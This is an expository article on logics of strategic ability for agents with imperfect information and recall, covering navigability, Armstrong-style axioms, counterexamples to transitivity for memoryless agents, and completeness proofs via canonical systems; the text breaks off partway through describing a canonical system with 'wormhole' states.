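# Logics of strategic ability for agents with imperfect information and imperfect recall

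## States, observations, memory and strategies

Logics of strategic ability are formal languages for stating what an agent or group of agents can bring about. The modern subject took shape in the early 2000s, when Marc Pauly published his logics of coalition power and Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman published alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups can enforce over time.

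Strategic ability is harder to analyse when agents have limited information. A robot in a building may be in one of two corridors that look identical to its sensors, and it may have no record of how it got there. Both limits reduce what the robot can achieve, and they also break some seemingly obvious laws of ability. For example, a robot without memory may be able to get from the entrance to the lift, and from the lift to the kitchen, but not from the entrance to the kitchen. A system with five states is enough to show why, but doing so requires defining exactly what the robot can see, what it can remember and what "can" means.

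### States, actions and classes

Deuser and Naumov (2018), in *Armstrong's Axioms and Navigation Strategies*, describe the agent's surroundings as a transition system with a set of states and a nonempty set of actions, which they call instructions. For each state w and action i, Δ(w, i) is the set of states that may come next if the agent performs i in w. The system is deterministic if Δ(w, i) always has exactly one member. If it sometimes has several, the system is nondeterministic, and the agent does not control which of them comes next. Deuser and Naumov (2020), in *On Composition of Bounded-Recall Plans*, interpret nondeterminism as the effect of other agents or of the environment.

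The set Δ(w, i) is never empty, so the agent can perform any action in any state. A modeller can still effectively rule out an action in some state by making it lead to a sink, a state with no way out.

The remaining component is an indistinguishability relation between states. It is an equivalence relation, so it splits the states into separate indistinguishability classes. States in the same class look the same to the agent, and a state that the agent can always recognise forms a class of its own.

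Different systems have different classes of indistinguishable states, but a logic needs one language for all systems. Deuser and Naumov therefore fix a finite set of names, called views, and let each system assign a class to each view. One can also start from an observation function, which maps every state to what the agent sees there. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the two presentations are equivalent because two states are indistinguishable exactly when they produce the same observation. The only difference is that, with an observation function, some views may belong to no state, such as the view "red room" in a building with no red rooms.

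The running example, from *Navigability with Intermediate Constraints* (Deuser and Naumov, 2018), can be pictured as five rooms in a row: x, a1, y, a2, z. The agent can recognise x, y and z but cannot tell a1 from a2. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and the system is deterministic.

| State | Its class | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | {x} | a1 | x |
| a1 | {a1, a2} | y | x |
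| y | {y} | a1 | a2 |
| a2 | {a1, a2} | y | z |
| z | {z} | a2 | z |

In both of the look-alike rooms, action 0 leads inward to y and action 1 leads outward to the nearer end of the row. An agent crossing from x to z must take action 0 in a1 and action 1 in a2, so it needs different actions in two rooms it cannot tell apart.

### What a strategy may depend on

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions that the agent has from the start and cannot revise. Since the rule can use only the agent's information, it must prescribe the same action wherever that information is the same. Johan van Benthem called such strategies uniform, and the term is now common. The agent's information depends on its memory.

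A memoryless strategy chooses an action based only on the class of the current state, so it is a function from classes to actions. The running example has four classes and two actions, so it has 2⁴ = 16 memoryless strategies. Deuser and Naumov give the example of the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner that turns when it hits a wall and keeps no record of earlier walls to navigate by. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) treats uniform memoryless strategies as a standard semantics under imperfect information, directly relevant to practical verification tools such as MCMAS.

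An agent with perfect recall can use everything it has observed and done. A history is a finite sequence w0, i1, w1, …, in, wn in which each state after the first is a possible result of performing the preceding action in the preceding state. Two histories are indistinguishable if they have the same length, contain the same actions in the same order, and have indistinguishable states at every position. A recall strategy is a function from classes of indistinguishable histories to actions.

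An agent can use the actions in its history, as well as the observations, to work out which state it is in. In the running example, an agent that leaves y sees a room that might be a1 or a2. If it remembers performing action 1, it knows that the room is a2, since action 0 would have led to a1. Memory does not help an agent that has just started, because the one-state histories "a1" and "a2" are indistinguishable. Any strategy, with or without memory, therefore prescribes the same first action in both.

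Sometimes that first action decides everything. In an eight-state system that Deuser and Naumov describe, states c and d look alike, action 0 leads from c into a sink, and action 1 leads from d into the same sink. No recall strategy can get the agent from this class to a goal outside it and the sink, although the goal they consider is within reach from each of the two states taken separately. Perfect recall is perfect memory of what the agent has seen, and it has seen nothing yet. (Between no memory and perfect recall lie machines with a limited number of memory states.)

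In a third approach, the agent ignores observations and follows a linear strategy, or linear plan, which is a fixed list of actions carried out in order. *A Logic of Knowing How* (Wang 2015) takes the idea from conformant planning, a branch of automated planning that looks for a plan that cannot fail despite uncertainty about the starting point. In the paper's example, someone knows that they are at one of several places on a floor, but not which one. They know how to reach safety if and only if a single list of moves leads there from every one of those places. Similarly, a doctor who has a cure for each of two possible causes of a symptom, but cannot tell which cause is present, does not know how to cure the patient.

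Wang does not assume that every action is possible everywhere, so he requires a list of actions to be strongly executable, meaning that the next action must be possible however the earlier steps turn out. In *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete*, Areces, Barceló and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an action a that may lead from s to t or to v, where action b is possible in t but not in v. The agent can complete the list a, b from s if a leads to t, but the list is not strongly executable at s because the agent may get stuck in v. The condition holds automatically in systems where every action is possible everywhere.

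Every memoryless strategy is also a recall strategy that depends only on the last observation. Where all actions are always possible, an agent with perfect recall can also follow any linear plan, since it can count its steps. Neither memoryless strategies nor linear plans are more general than the other, because only a linear plan can prescribe different actions on two visits to the same class and only a memoryless strategy can react to what the agent sees. Deuser and Naumov give a twelve-state system in which a single memoryless strategy leads from any of three indistinguishable states to another class, while no single list of actions works for all three.

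### What it means to be able to get there

A path under a strategy s is an infinite sequence of states and actions w0, i1, w1, i2, w2, … in which each action is the one s prescribes at that point and each state after w0 is a possible result of the action before it. A starting state has exactly one path under s in a deterministic system, but may have many in a nondeterministic one.

Let A and B be sets of views. Write Path(s, A) for the set of all paths under s that begin in a state of some class in A, and Visit(B) for the set of all paths that pass through a state of some class in B at least once. Then

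A ▷ B is true in a system if there is a strategy s such that Path(s, A) ⊆ Visit(B).

This relation is called navigability. The definition leaves open which strategies are available, so there is one version of ▷ for memoryless strategies and another for recall strategies. The order of the quantifiers is the important part. One strategy must come first, and it must then work for every starting state and every way in which the system may unfold. It is not enough for each starting state to have a suitable strategy of its own, because the agent would not know which of them to use. (Some logics of ability also have a weaker notion, called objective ability, which requires success only from the actual state.)

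Requiring a strategy to succeed on every path is strict. If action 0 in a1 of the running example could lead either to y or back to x, an agent that always plays 0 might go back and forth between x and a1 for ever. That one path defeats the strategy, even if the agent seems likely to reach y eventually, because the definition doesn't use probabilities. Deuser and Naumov point out that this requirement also differs from the usual convention for nondeterministic automata, which accept an input if at least one run succeeds. They suggest thinking of navigation as a game between the agent and its environment.

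A path only has to pass through the goal and need not stay there. Wang's condition for linear plans instead requires the agent to be at the goal when the plan ends.

In the running example, let the views x, y and z name the three one-state classes, and let a name the class {a1, a2}.

- If the agent always plays 0, it goes from x to a1 and then to y. So {x} ▷ {y} holds for memoryless strategies.
- If it always plays 1, it goes from y to a2 and then to z. So {y} ▷ {z} holds for memoryless strategies too.
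- The list 0, 0, 1, 1 takes it from x through a1, y and a2 to z. An agent with perfect recall can get the same result by playing 0 until it has seen y and 1 from then on. So {x} ▷ {z} holds for recall strategies.

No memoryless strategy leads from x to z. Any such strategy prescribes a single action for the class {a1, a2}, which leaves two cases.

Suppose the agent chooses action 0 in both a1 and a2. It may get from x through a1 to y. From y, one action leads to a1 and the other to a2, and action 0 leads from either room directly back to y. The agent never enters z, because the only way into z from another room is action 1 in a2.

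Suppose the action is 1. The only transition out of x leads to a1, where action 1 leads back to x, so the agent never reaches y.

Neither case depends on what the strategy prescribes in x, y and z, so the argument covers all 16 memoryless strategies. Each half of the journey has a good memoryless plan, but the two plans prescribe different actions in the one place where the agent cannot tell which half it is in.

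The next table shows the results of the same kind of check for every pair of classes in the example. In it, "m" means that a memoryless strategy leads from the row's class to the column's class, and "r" means that only a strategy with memory does.

| From | to x | to a | to y | to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | m | m | m | r |
| a | r | m | m | r |
| y | m | m | m | m |
| z | r | m | m | m |

In the row for a, an agent with memory can be sure of getting to z even if it doesn't know whether it starts in a1 or a2. It first plays 0, which leads to y from either room, so it then knows where it is and can reach z by playing 1 twice.

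That row also shows why A and B are sets of classes rather than single classes. A memoryless agent that starts in class a and plays 1 is sure to reach either x or z, since a1 leads to x and a2 leads to z, but it has no strategy that guarantees x and none that guarantees z. So {a} ▷ {x, z} is true while {a} ▷ {x} and {a} ▷ {z} are false, and facts about single goals do not determine facts about sets of goals. The same problem arises for sets of starting classes. *Navigability with Imperfect Information* (Deuser and Naumov, 2017) describes a system in which one memoryless strategy leads from b to d and another leads from f to d, but none does both, because the two routes pass through states that the agent cannot tell apart and that require opposite actions.

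Classes also have a practical advantage over individual states as goals. If the goal were the state a1 alone, an agent without memory could reach it without being able to tell that it had.

### Valid principles and proofs

Whether {x} ▷ {y} is true depends on the system. A logic of navigability deals with the valid formulas, which are true in every system, whatever its states, actions and classes. Formulas are built from statements A ▷ B, with A and B nonempty, using "not" and "if … then". One valid principle is reflexivity: A ▷ B whenever A ⊆ B. Any strategy works here, because the agent is at the goal before it moves. Another is monotonicity: if A ⊆ A′, then A′ ▷ B implies A ▷ B, because a strategy that works from every class in A′ also works from every class in A.

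When ▷ refers to memoryless strategies, A ▷ B and B ▷ C do not together imply A ▷ C. The running example is a counterexample.

Logicians organise the valid principles by choosing a short list of axioms and a rule for deriving further formulas from them. The usual rule is modus ponens, which lets one infer ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". A formula is provable if one can derive it from the axioms in finitely many steps.

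The proof system is sound if every provable formula is valid. This is usually routine to check, by showing that each axiom is true in every system and that the rule never leads from true formulas to a false one.

The system is complete if every valid formula is provable, which is much harder to establish. Suppose reflexivity is the only axiom besides the ordinary laws of "not" and "if … then". This system is sound but incomplete, since it cannot prove monotonicity. To see this, let A ▷ B temporarily mean that either A ⊆ B, or A = {u, v} and B = {w}. Reflexivity is true under this reading, and so is everything that follows from it. Monotonicity is false, because {u, v} ▷ {w} is true and {u} ▷ {w} is not. So monotonicity does not follow from reflexivity, even though it is true of every real agent. We could add it as an axiom, but other valid formulas might still be unprovable. A completeness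 theorem shows that none are.

The standard proof of such a theorem shows that every unprovable formula is false in some system. It proves this contrapositive because nobody can go through the valid formulas one at a time. The proof has four steps.

1. Take a formula φ that is not provable. Then its negation, "not φ", is consistent with the axioms, which means that no contradiction follows from it.
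2. Go through all the formulas of the language and add each one that leaves the collection consistent. The result is a maximal consistent set: for every formula ψ it contains either ψ or "not ψ", never both, and it contains everything that follows from its members.
3. Use this set as a blueprint for a transition system, called the canonical system.
4. Prove that a formula is true in the canonical system exactly when it belongs to the set. Since "not φ" belongs to the set, φ is false in the system, and so φ is not valid.

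A maximal consistent set describes a system as fully as the language permits. With four views there are 15 nonempty sets of views, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 statements of the form A ▷ B. A maximal consistent set amounts to a choice of which of these statements are true, consistent with the axioms. The formulas true in the running example form one such set. Step 2 produces others without giving a system in which their formulas are true, and the main task of the proof is to supply one.

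Almost all the difficulty in step 4 comes from the simple statements A ▷ B. If A ▷ B belongs to the set, the canonical system must contain a strategy that leads from A to B. This is fairly easy to arrange, since one can add special actions to the system for that purpose. The converse is harder. If A ▷ B does not belong to the set, no strategy may lead from A to B, including strategies that combine the special actions in unintended ways. In Deuser and Naumov's proof for agents with limited memory, the first direction takes about two pages and the second takes most of the rest.

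Canonical systems vary with the language. A statement A ▷ B is about a whole system rather than a particular state, so Deuser and Naumov use one maximal consistent set to describe the entire system. Wang's language also contains ordinary propositions, whose truth can vary between states. In his proof, each state is a maximal consistent set. All the states contain the same know-how statements, and the canonical system has one action for each of these statements.

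Every completeness theorem is relative to a class of systems, a kind of strategy and a language. Changing the strategies from memoryless to recall changes which formulas are valid. A richer language may have new laws that the old one could not express. In the language of plain A ▷ B, no useful law for chaining journeys holds for memoryless agents, but Deuser and Naumov found one by adding a record of the classes the agent passes through.

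## Navigation with perfect recall and Armstrong's axioms

If an agent with perfect recall can get from A to B and from B to C, it can get from A to C, however little it sees on the way. Deuser and Naumov proved that this law and two simpler ones yield every valid principle about A ▷ B for recall strategies. They describe their complete systems for recall and memoryless strategies as the first of their kind.

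The language is the same as before, with A and B nonempty. The axioms are the tautologies of propositional logic and three principles:

- Reflexivity: A ▷ B, where A ⊆ B.
- Augmentation: if A ▷ B, then A ∪ C ▷ B ∪ C.
- Transitivity: if A ▷ B and B ▷ C, then A ▷ C.

Modus ponens is the only rule. Monotonicity is not on the list because it now follows from Reflexivity and Transitivity. If A ⊆ A′, then A ▷ A′ by Reflexivity, so A′ ▷ B implies A ▷ B by Transitivity. The same two axioms show that an agent that can reach B from A can also reach any set of classes B′ ⊇ B.

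### The same axioms in database theory

The axioms bear the name of William Armstrong, who published a theory of dependencies in databases in 1974. A set of columns X in a table determines a set of columns Y, written X → Y, if any two rows that agree on X also agree on Y. This is a functional dependency. The textbook chapter *Functional Dependencies* illustrates it with a table of flight assignments, which includes these rows:

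| Pilot | Flight | Date | Departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cushing | 83 | 9 Aug | 10:15 am |
| Clark | 83 | 11 Aug | 10:15 am |
| Chin | 116 | 12 Aug | 1:25 pm |
| Copely | 281 | 9 Aug | 5:50 am |
| Copely | 412 | 15 Aug | 1:25 pm |

Flight determines Departs, since both rows for flight 83 have the same time. Departs does not determine Flight, because flights 116 and 412 leave at the same time. Flight and Date together determine Pilot, but neither does alone, because flight 83 had two different pilots and two different pilots flew on 9 August.

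The encyclopedia entry *Armstrong Axioms* (Kolahi, 2016) gives three rules for databases. Reflexivity is X → Y whenever Y ⊆ X, Augmentation allows adding the same columns to both sides, and Transitivity derives X → Z from X → Y and Y → Z. Reflexivity is reversed for navigation, because a set of columns determines its subsets, whereas an agent can get from a set of classes to any superset. So A ▷ B behaves like the dependency B → A.

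Reversing the arrows turns the flight table into a navigation problem whose views are the column names. The agent can get from Departs to Flight but not the other way. From Pilot, it can guarantee reaching either Flight or Date, but it can't guarantee reaching either one individually.

Several different lists are called Armstrong's axioms. *Armstrong's Axioms* (Armstrong, Nakamura and Rudnicki, 2002) translates the whole 1974 paper into a language that a computer can check. Its version has four conditions: every set determines itself; dependencies are transitive; a dependency still holds if one enlarges its left side or shrinks its right side; and X → Y and X′ → Y′ together give X ∪ X′ → Y ∪ Y′. These conditions allow the same derivations as Kolahi's three rules.

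*Functional Dependencies* explains that if a set of dependencies is closed under the shared axioms, meaning that it already contains everything derivable from it, then some table satisfies exactly those dependencies. Deuser and Naumov's canonical system likewise satisfies exactly the navigability statements in a given closed set. Every pattern of navigability that is possible with perfect recall therefore also occurs, with the arrows reversed, as the pattern of dependencies in some table, and vice versa, so a procedure that tests whether one dependency follows from others also works for navigability.

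But the match does not translate strategies into rows or explain why navigation obeys the axioms. Transitivity is almost immediate for tables, because two rows that agree on X also agree on Y, and therefore on Z. For navigation, proving transitivity requires constructing a new strategy from two existing ones.

The match also depends on excluding empty sets. If every row of a table has the same value in column Y, the empty set of columns determines Y. The reversed statement, {Y} ▷ ∅, is false in every transition system, because no path can visit a class that belongs to the empty set. Deuser and Naumov note that if their language allowed empty sets, they would need another axiom to rule out A ▷ ∅ for nonempty A.

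### Soundness and the use of memory

Reflexivity and Augmentation are both sound because an agent that starts at the goal has already reached it. For Augmentation, suppose that a strategy takes the agent from A to B, and let the agent use the same strategy from any class in A ∪ C, with B ∪ C as the goal. If the agent starts in A, it reaches B. If it starts in C, it is already at the goal.

For Transitivity, let s₁ be a recall strategy that leads from A to B, and s₂ one that leads from B to C. Deuser and Naumov combine them as follows:

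1. As long as the history contains no state of a class in B, the agent does what s₁ prescribes.
2. Once the history contains such a state, the agent ignores everything before the first one and does what s₂ prescribes for the rest of the history.

In the five-room example, let s₁ be "always 0", let s₂ be "always 1", and let B be {y}. An agent that starts in x and enters a1 has the history x, 0, a1. It has not yet seen y, so it follows s₁ and plays 0. Later it enters a2, which looks the same as a1, but its history is now x, 0, a1, 0, y, 1, a2. It drops the part before y, which leaves y, 1, a2, and follows s₂ by playing 1.

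This rule is a strategy only if it prescribes the same action after any two indistinguishable histories. Such histories run through the same classes in the same order, so if one enters B at its fifth state, the other does too, and the parts that remain after the cut are also indistinguishable. This argument requires B to consist of whole classes. If the intermediate goal were the single state a1, the agent might not know when to switch.

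Every path under the combined strategy that starts in A reaches B, because a path that never did would follow s₁ throughout, and every path under s₁ from A reaches B. From its first state in B onwards, the path follows s₂, and every path under s₂ that starts in B visits C. So every path under the combined strategy from A visits C, and A ▷ C is true.

The agent needs memory to know whether it has already been in B. Even if s₁ and s₂ are both memoryless, the combined strategy can prescribe different actions in the same class before and after the visit to B, so it need not be memoryless. One bit of memory is enough in this case. If s₂ itself uses memory, the agent must also remember what has happened since it switched to s₂.

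Reflexivity and Augmentation do not require any switch, so they also hold for agents without memory, but Transitivity fails for these agents. Deuser and Naumov point out that the laws for the two kinds of agent differ only in Transitivity, which they describe as perhaps unexpected.

### A derivation of the union principle

Suppose an agent can reach C from A and can also reach C from B. The union principle states that one strategy then works from both: if A ▷ C and B ▷ C, then A ∪ B ▷ C. This is not obvious, since the two original strategies may prescribe different actions in the same class. Deuser and Naumov derive it from the axioms and use it in their completeness proof. In full, the derivation is:

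1. A ▷ C, by assumption.
2. A ∪ B ▷ C ∪ B, by Augmentation from line 1, adding B to both sides.
3. B ▷ C, by assumption.
4. B ∪ C ▷ C, by Augmentation from line 3, adding C to both sides. The right side is C ∪ C, which is just C.
5. A ∪ B ▷ C, by Transitivity from lines 2 and 4.

The soundness proof turns this derivation into a strategy. The agent follows its plan for A until it sees a class in B or C. If the class is in C, the agent has arrived. If it is in B, the agent switches to its plan for B. An agent that starts in B switches at once. One that starts in A can safely switch partway through, because the plan for B works from every state of every class in B.

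The derivation uses Transitivity, and the principle fails without memory. The earlier system is a counterexample because it has memoryless strategies that lead from b to d and from f to d, but none that does both.

With perfect recall, the union principle and Monotonicity together imply that A ▷ B is true exactly when {a} ▷ B is true for every view a in A, so it is enough to consider statements with a single starting view. With four views, this reduces the 225 statements A ▷ B to 60. Reflexivity makes 32 of these true because the starting view is already in the goal, which leaves 28 open.

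Sets of goals remain necessary even with perfect recall, for example when the environment chooses which of two sinks the agent will enter.

### The canonical system

The completeness proof follows the four steps described earlier. Deuser and Naumov's canonical system for a maximal consistent set X has one state for each view, plus a sink. Every state forms a class of its own, so the agent always knows where it is. For each statement A ▷ B in X there is an action, which they write as the pair (A, B). In a state that belongs to A, this action leads to some state in B, and the environment chooses which. In any other state it leads to the sink. In symbols,

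Δ(w, (A, B)) = B if w ∈ A, and Δ(w, (A, B)) = {sink} otherwise.

A small case shows how this works. The formula "if {p} ▷ {q}, then {q} ▷ {p}" is false for a one-way street, so the axioms cannot prove it. With only the views p and q, there are nine statements A ▷ B. Let X contain {p} ▷ {q} but not {q} ▷ {p}. The axioms then settle the other seven. Five are cases of Reflexivity, {p, q} ▷ {q} follows by Augmentation, and {p, q} ▷ {p} must be false, since it would imply {q} ▷ {p}. So X contains seven statements, and the canonical system has seven actions:

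| Action | From p | From q |
|---|---|---|
| ({p}, {p}) | p | sink |
| ({p}, {q}) | q | sink |
| ({p}, {p, q}) | p or q | sink |
| ({q}, {q}) | sink | q |
| ({q}, {p, q}) | sink | p or q |
| ({p, q}, {q}) | q | q |
| ({p, q}, {p, q}) | p or q | p or q |

The agent can go from p to q in one step. Two of the actions may take it from q to p, but both may also leave it in q, and this can happen every time. No strategy guarantees a return to p, so the formula is false in this system. The proof relies here on the strict definition of navigability. If a strategy needed only some chance of success, the actions that come from Reflexivity would make {q} ▷ {p} true.

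If A ▷ B belongs to X, then it is true in the canonical system, because an agent that plays (A, B) gets from A to B in its first move.

The converse is harder to prove. Suppose that some recall strategy s leads from a set E to a set G in the canonical system. One must show that E ▷ G follows from X, no matter how s combines the actions and uses the history.

Deuser and Naumov work backwards from the goal. They define a growing chain of sets of states:

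- G₀ is G itself.
- Gₙ₊₁ contains everything in Gₙ. It also contains each state w in which some history ends after which s prescribes an action that is certain to lead from w into Gₙ.

Since s has memory, it may prescribe different actions on different visits to w. For w to join the chain, it is enough that s prescribes a suitable action there after one history.

The sink never joins. It is not in G₀, and every action in the sink leads back to the sink, so it could join at a later stage only if it were already there at the previous one.

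Next, they turn each step of the chain into a derivation. Let g be a state in Gₙ₊₁. If g is already in Gₙ, then {g} ▷ Gₙ is a case of Reflexivity. Otherwise, s prescribes some action (A, B) in g that is certain to lead into Gₙ. The state g must belong to A, because the action would otherwise lead to the sink, which is not in Gₙ. So the action can lead to any state in B, and all of B must lie in Gₙ. This gives three statements:

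- {g} ▷ A, by Reflexivity, since g is in A.
- A ▷ B, which belongs to X, because the action (A, B) would not exist otherwise.
- B ▷ Gₙ, by Reflexivity, since B ⊆ Gₙ.

Applying Transitivity twice yields {g} ▷ Gₙ. This holds for every g in Gₙ₊₁, so the union principle gives Gₙ₊₁ ▷ Gₙ. By induction, using Transitivity once per stage, Gₙ ▷ G for every n.

For example, suppose that X contains {p} ▷ {q, r} and {q} ▷ {r}. Let the strategy play ({p}, {q, r}) in p and ({q}, {r}) in q, with r as the goal. Then G₀ is {r}. The state q joins at the next stage because its action leads to r, and p joins one stage later because its action leads to q or r. The corresponding derivation first shows {q, r} ▷ {r} and then combines it with {p} ▷ {q, r} to give {p} ▷ {r}.

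There are finitely many views, so the chain stops growing at a largest set G∞. If E ⊆ G∞, then E ▷ G∞ by Reflexivity and G∞ ▷ G by the induction, so E ▷ G follows from X.

It remains to exclude the case in which some state w₀ of E lies outside G∞. Take any history that ends in a state outside G∞. The action that s prescribes there must have at least one possible result outside G∞, because otherwise the state would have joined the chain. If the environment chooses such a result after every move, starting from w₀, it produces an infinite path under s that never visits G. This contradicts the assumption that s leads from E to G. The argument holds for every history, because a state stays outside the chain only if no history that ends in it leads to a suitable action.

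So a statement A ▷ B is true in the canonical system exactly when it belongs to X, which was the hard part of the completeness proof.

The database proof has a close counterpart to this chain. Given an underivable dependency X → Y, *Functional Dependencies* collects all the columns that X provably determines and constructs a table of two rows that agree on exactly those columns. This table satisfies every derivable dependency but violates X → Y. The collected columns correspond to the classes from which an agent can reach its goal. Two rows are enough to refute the dependency, but the navigation proof needs an environment that can keep the agent away from its goal forever.

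### Why the canonical system needs no look-alike states

The theorem is about agents with imperfect information, but the agent in the canonical system can recognise every state. Deuser and Naumov call it surprising that such a system is sufficient.

For agents with perfect recall, the same formulas of this language are valid whether or not some states look alike. Any formula that fails for some agent with perfect recall is unprovable, so it also fails in a canonical system, where the agent can tell all states apart.

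Imperfect information still affects what an agent can do in a particular building, as the look-alike states c and d in the earlier eight-state system showed. But the theorem rules out any general law about A ▷ B that would show whether a building has such states.

The reason is that uncertainty about the present state can look like uncertainty about the result of an action. If an agent in the class {a1, a2} of the five-room example plays 1, it will arrive in x or z, but it cannot tell which beforehand. A fully informed agent would be in the same position in a single room where the environment determines whether action 1 leads to x or z. Statements of the form A ▷ B do not distinguish the two cases. Richer languages may, especially those with a separate symbol for knowledge. The logic of what coalitions know how to do has a special axiom for perfect recall.

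The chain of sets also shows that an agent that recognises every state of a finite system does not need memory. If a recall strategy takes the agent from E to G, then all of E lies in the chain for G, by the argument above. For each state that joins the chain, the agent can fix one action that is certain to lead to the stage before. These choices depend only on the current state, so they form a memoryless strategy, and each move brings the agent at least one stage closer to G. In a finite system, transitivity can therefore fail only for an agent that has neither perfect recall nor perfect information.

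## Navigation without memory

An agent without memory obeys fewer laws than one with perfect recall. Deuser and Naumov proved exactly which laws remain in a second completeness theorem. The language is the same, but A ▷ B now means that a memoryless strategy leads from A to B. They keep two of Armstrong's axioms and replace Transitivity with a weaker principle:

- Reflexivity: A ▷ B, where A ⊆ B.
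- Augmentation: if A ▷ B, then A ∪ C ▷ B ∪ C.
- Monotonicity: if A′ ▷ B, then A ▷ B, where A ⊆ A′.

All three are sound because none of them requires the agent to switch strategies partway. Transitivity does require a switch, and the five-room example refutes it because the agent would need different actions in the look-alike rooms a1 and a2 to cross from x through y to z.

### What Monotonicity adds

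With perfect recall, Monotonicity follows from Reflexivity and Transitivity. Without Transitivity it has to be an axiom, since Reflexivity and Augmentation do not imply it. To see this, suppose there are three views u, v and w, and let A ▷ B temporarily mean that A ⊆ B or that A and B together contain all three views. Reflexivity is true under this reading, and so is Augmentation, because adding the same views to both sides preserves each condition. But {u, v} ▷ {w} is true and {u} ▷ {w} is false, so Monotonicity fails.

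Monotonicity only changes the starting set. One would also expect a law for the goal: an agent that can reach B can reach any larger set B′. This law needs no axiom of its own, because one can derive it:

1. A ▷ B, by assumption.
2. A ∪ B′ ▷ B′, by Augmentation from line 1, adding B′ to both sides. The right side is B ∪ B′, which is just B′ because B ⊆ B′.
3. A ▷ B′, by Monotonicity from line 2, since A ⊆ A ∪ B′.

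This derivation explains why two accounts of the theorem differ. In *Navigability with Imperfect Information*, Deuser and Naumov describe their system for memoryless agents as having two monotonicity axioms, one for the starting set and one for the goal. The published version of *Armstrong's Axioms and Navigation Strategies* lists only the first. The same formulas are provable from both lists, so the axiom for the goal was redundant. Deuser and Naumov later derived it in much the same way for agents with limited memory.

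A similar argument shows that any overlap between start and goal is irrelevant. Suppose that A \ B, the set of views in A but not in B, is nonempty. If A ▷ B, then A \ B ▷ B by Monotonicity. Conversely, if A \ B ▷ B, then adding B to both sides gives A ∪ B ▷ B, and Monotonicity gives A ▷ B. So it is enough to know which statements A ▷ B are true when A and B have no view in common.

With four views, 50 of the 225 statements are of this kind. For agents with perfect recall only 28 are open, because one can also split up the starting set. A true statement must remain true if one shrinks its starting set or enlarges its goal. The completeness theorem implies that this is the only constraint on the 50, so any pattern that respects it occurs in some system.

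### Forgetting a failed attempt

Transitivity can fail even when the agent starts one action away from its goal. The following system simplifies a case from Deuser and Naumov. Two rooms, r1 and r2, look alike. Action 1 leads from r1 to the exit, and action 0 leads from r2 to the exit. The wrong action leads into a closet, k1 from r1 and k2 from r2. The agent can recognise each closet, and every action there leads back to the adjoining room.

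An agent with perfect recall can start by playing 0. If it started in r2, it is now at the exit. If it started in r1, it is in k1, so it goes back and plays 1. A memoryless agent that plays 0 in r1 also ends up in k1 and goes back, but then it plays 0 again and repeats the loop forever. If it plays 1 in both rooms instead, it gets stuck in the same way when it starts in r2.

Let r be the class of the two rooms, k the class {k1} and d the exit. "Always 0" shows that {r} ▷ {k, d}, and "always 1" shows that {k, d} ▷ {d}. But {r} ▷ {d} is false. In k1 the agent can work out which room comes next, but it forgets this as soon as it steps back into the room.

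### Why the language needs sets of classes

The five-room example has already shown that goals must be sets of classes. Deuser and Naumov make the same point with T0, the eight-state system that contains the look-alike states c and d. The agent cannot tell states a and b apart, but it can recognise e, f and g. The transitions that matter are:

| State | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
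| a | g | e |
| b | g | f |

Action 1 leads from g to a. Let u name the class {a, b}, and let e, f and g also name their own classes. An agent that always plays 1 reaches e or f from either state in u, so {u} ▷ {e, f} is true.

No memoryless strategy guarantees e. If the agent starts in b and plays 0 in a and b, it never leaves a, b and g. If it plays 1 in both instead, it goes to f and then never leaves b, d, f and h, where h is a sink. A similar argument rules out a memoryless strategy for f. The agent can therefore be sure of reaching "e or f", but not of reaching e in particular or f in particular.

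An agent with perfect recall can ensure that it reaches e. It plays 0 once, which takes it to g from either starting state. It then plays 1 to get to a, and 1 again to get to e. The second time it is in the class {a, b}, it knows that the state is a because it has just come from g. T0 is another counterexample to Transitivity for memoryless strategies, because {u} ▷ {g} and {g} ▷ {e} are true but {u} ▷ {e} is false.

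A complete list of the facts about single classes is not enough to determine whether {u} ▷ {e, f} is true, as two small systems show. Each has three states, p, e and f, all of which the agent can recognise, and there is no way out of e or f. In the first system, every action in p leads to e or f, and the environment chooses which. In the second, every action in p leads back to p. In neither system can the agent guarantee reaching e from p, or f from p. The same statements with a single class on each side are therefore true in both systems, but {p} ▷ {e, f} is true only in the first.

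### Two starting points, one plan

For a memoryless agent, sets are also necessary on the left, because the union principle fails. This six-state system shows how:

| State | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| p | w1 | w1 |
| q | w2 | w2 |
| w1 | g | sink |
| w2 | sink | g |
| g | g | g |
| sink | sink | sink |

The agent cannot distinguish w1 from w2 but recognises every other state. "Always 0" takes it from p through w1 to g, and "always 1" takes it from q through w2 to g. So {p} ▷ {g} and {q} ▷ {g} are both true.

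Any memoryless strategy prescribes the same action in w1 and w2. If that action is 0, an agent that starts in q ends up in the sink, and if it is 1, an agent that starts in p ends up there. So {p, q} ▷ {g} is false.

The agent knows at the start whether it is in p or q, but this information is no use there because both actions have the same result. One step later, when the information would be useful, the agent has forgotten it. An agent with perfect recall would remember its starting point and choose accordingly.

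The earlier derivation of the union principle fails here at its last step, which uses Transitivity. Both {p, q} ▷ {q, g} and {q, g} ▷ {g} are true, but {p, q} ▷ {g} is false.

In all these counterexamples, the two strategies prescribe different actions in some class that both routes use. When there is no such class, the agent can combine the strategies without memory. Deuser and Naumov use this fact to formulate a restricted law of transitivity in a language that records the classes along the route.

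### A canonical system with wormholes

The completeness proof has the same outline as before, but it needs a different canonical system. The one for perfect recall is finite and has no indistinguishable states, so Transitivity holds in it even for memoryless agents. It therefore cannot be a model of a maximal consistent set X that contains {x} ▷ {y} and {y} ▷ {z} but not {x} ▷ {z}.

The new system has to contain states that the agent cannot tell apart but in which it needs different actions. In the simplest case of a construction in *On Composition of Bounded-Recall Plans*, Deuser and Naumov put five states in a row, x, w1, y, w2 and z, and make w1 and w2 indistinguishable to the agent. Action 0 leads from x to w1 and from y to w2. Action 1 leads from w1 to y, and action 2 leads from w2 to z. Every other move ends in a sink. A memoryless agent can get from x to y or from y to z, but not from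 x to z, because it would have to play 1 in w1 and 2 in w2.

The canonical system generalises this idea. In the system for perfect recall, an action (A, B) leads directly from any state in A to some state in B. For memoryless agents, Deuser and Naumov insert an intermediate state, which they call a wormhole. Their system has three kinds of states:

- one state for each view, which the agent can recognise;
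- a sink, which the agent can also recognise;
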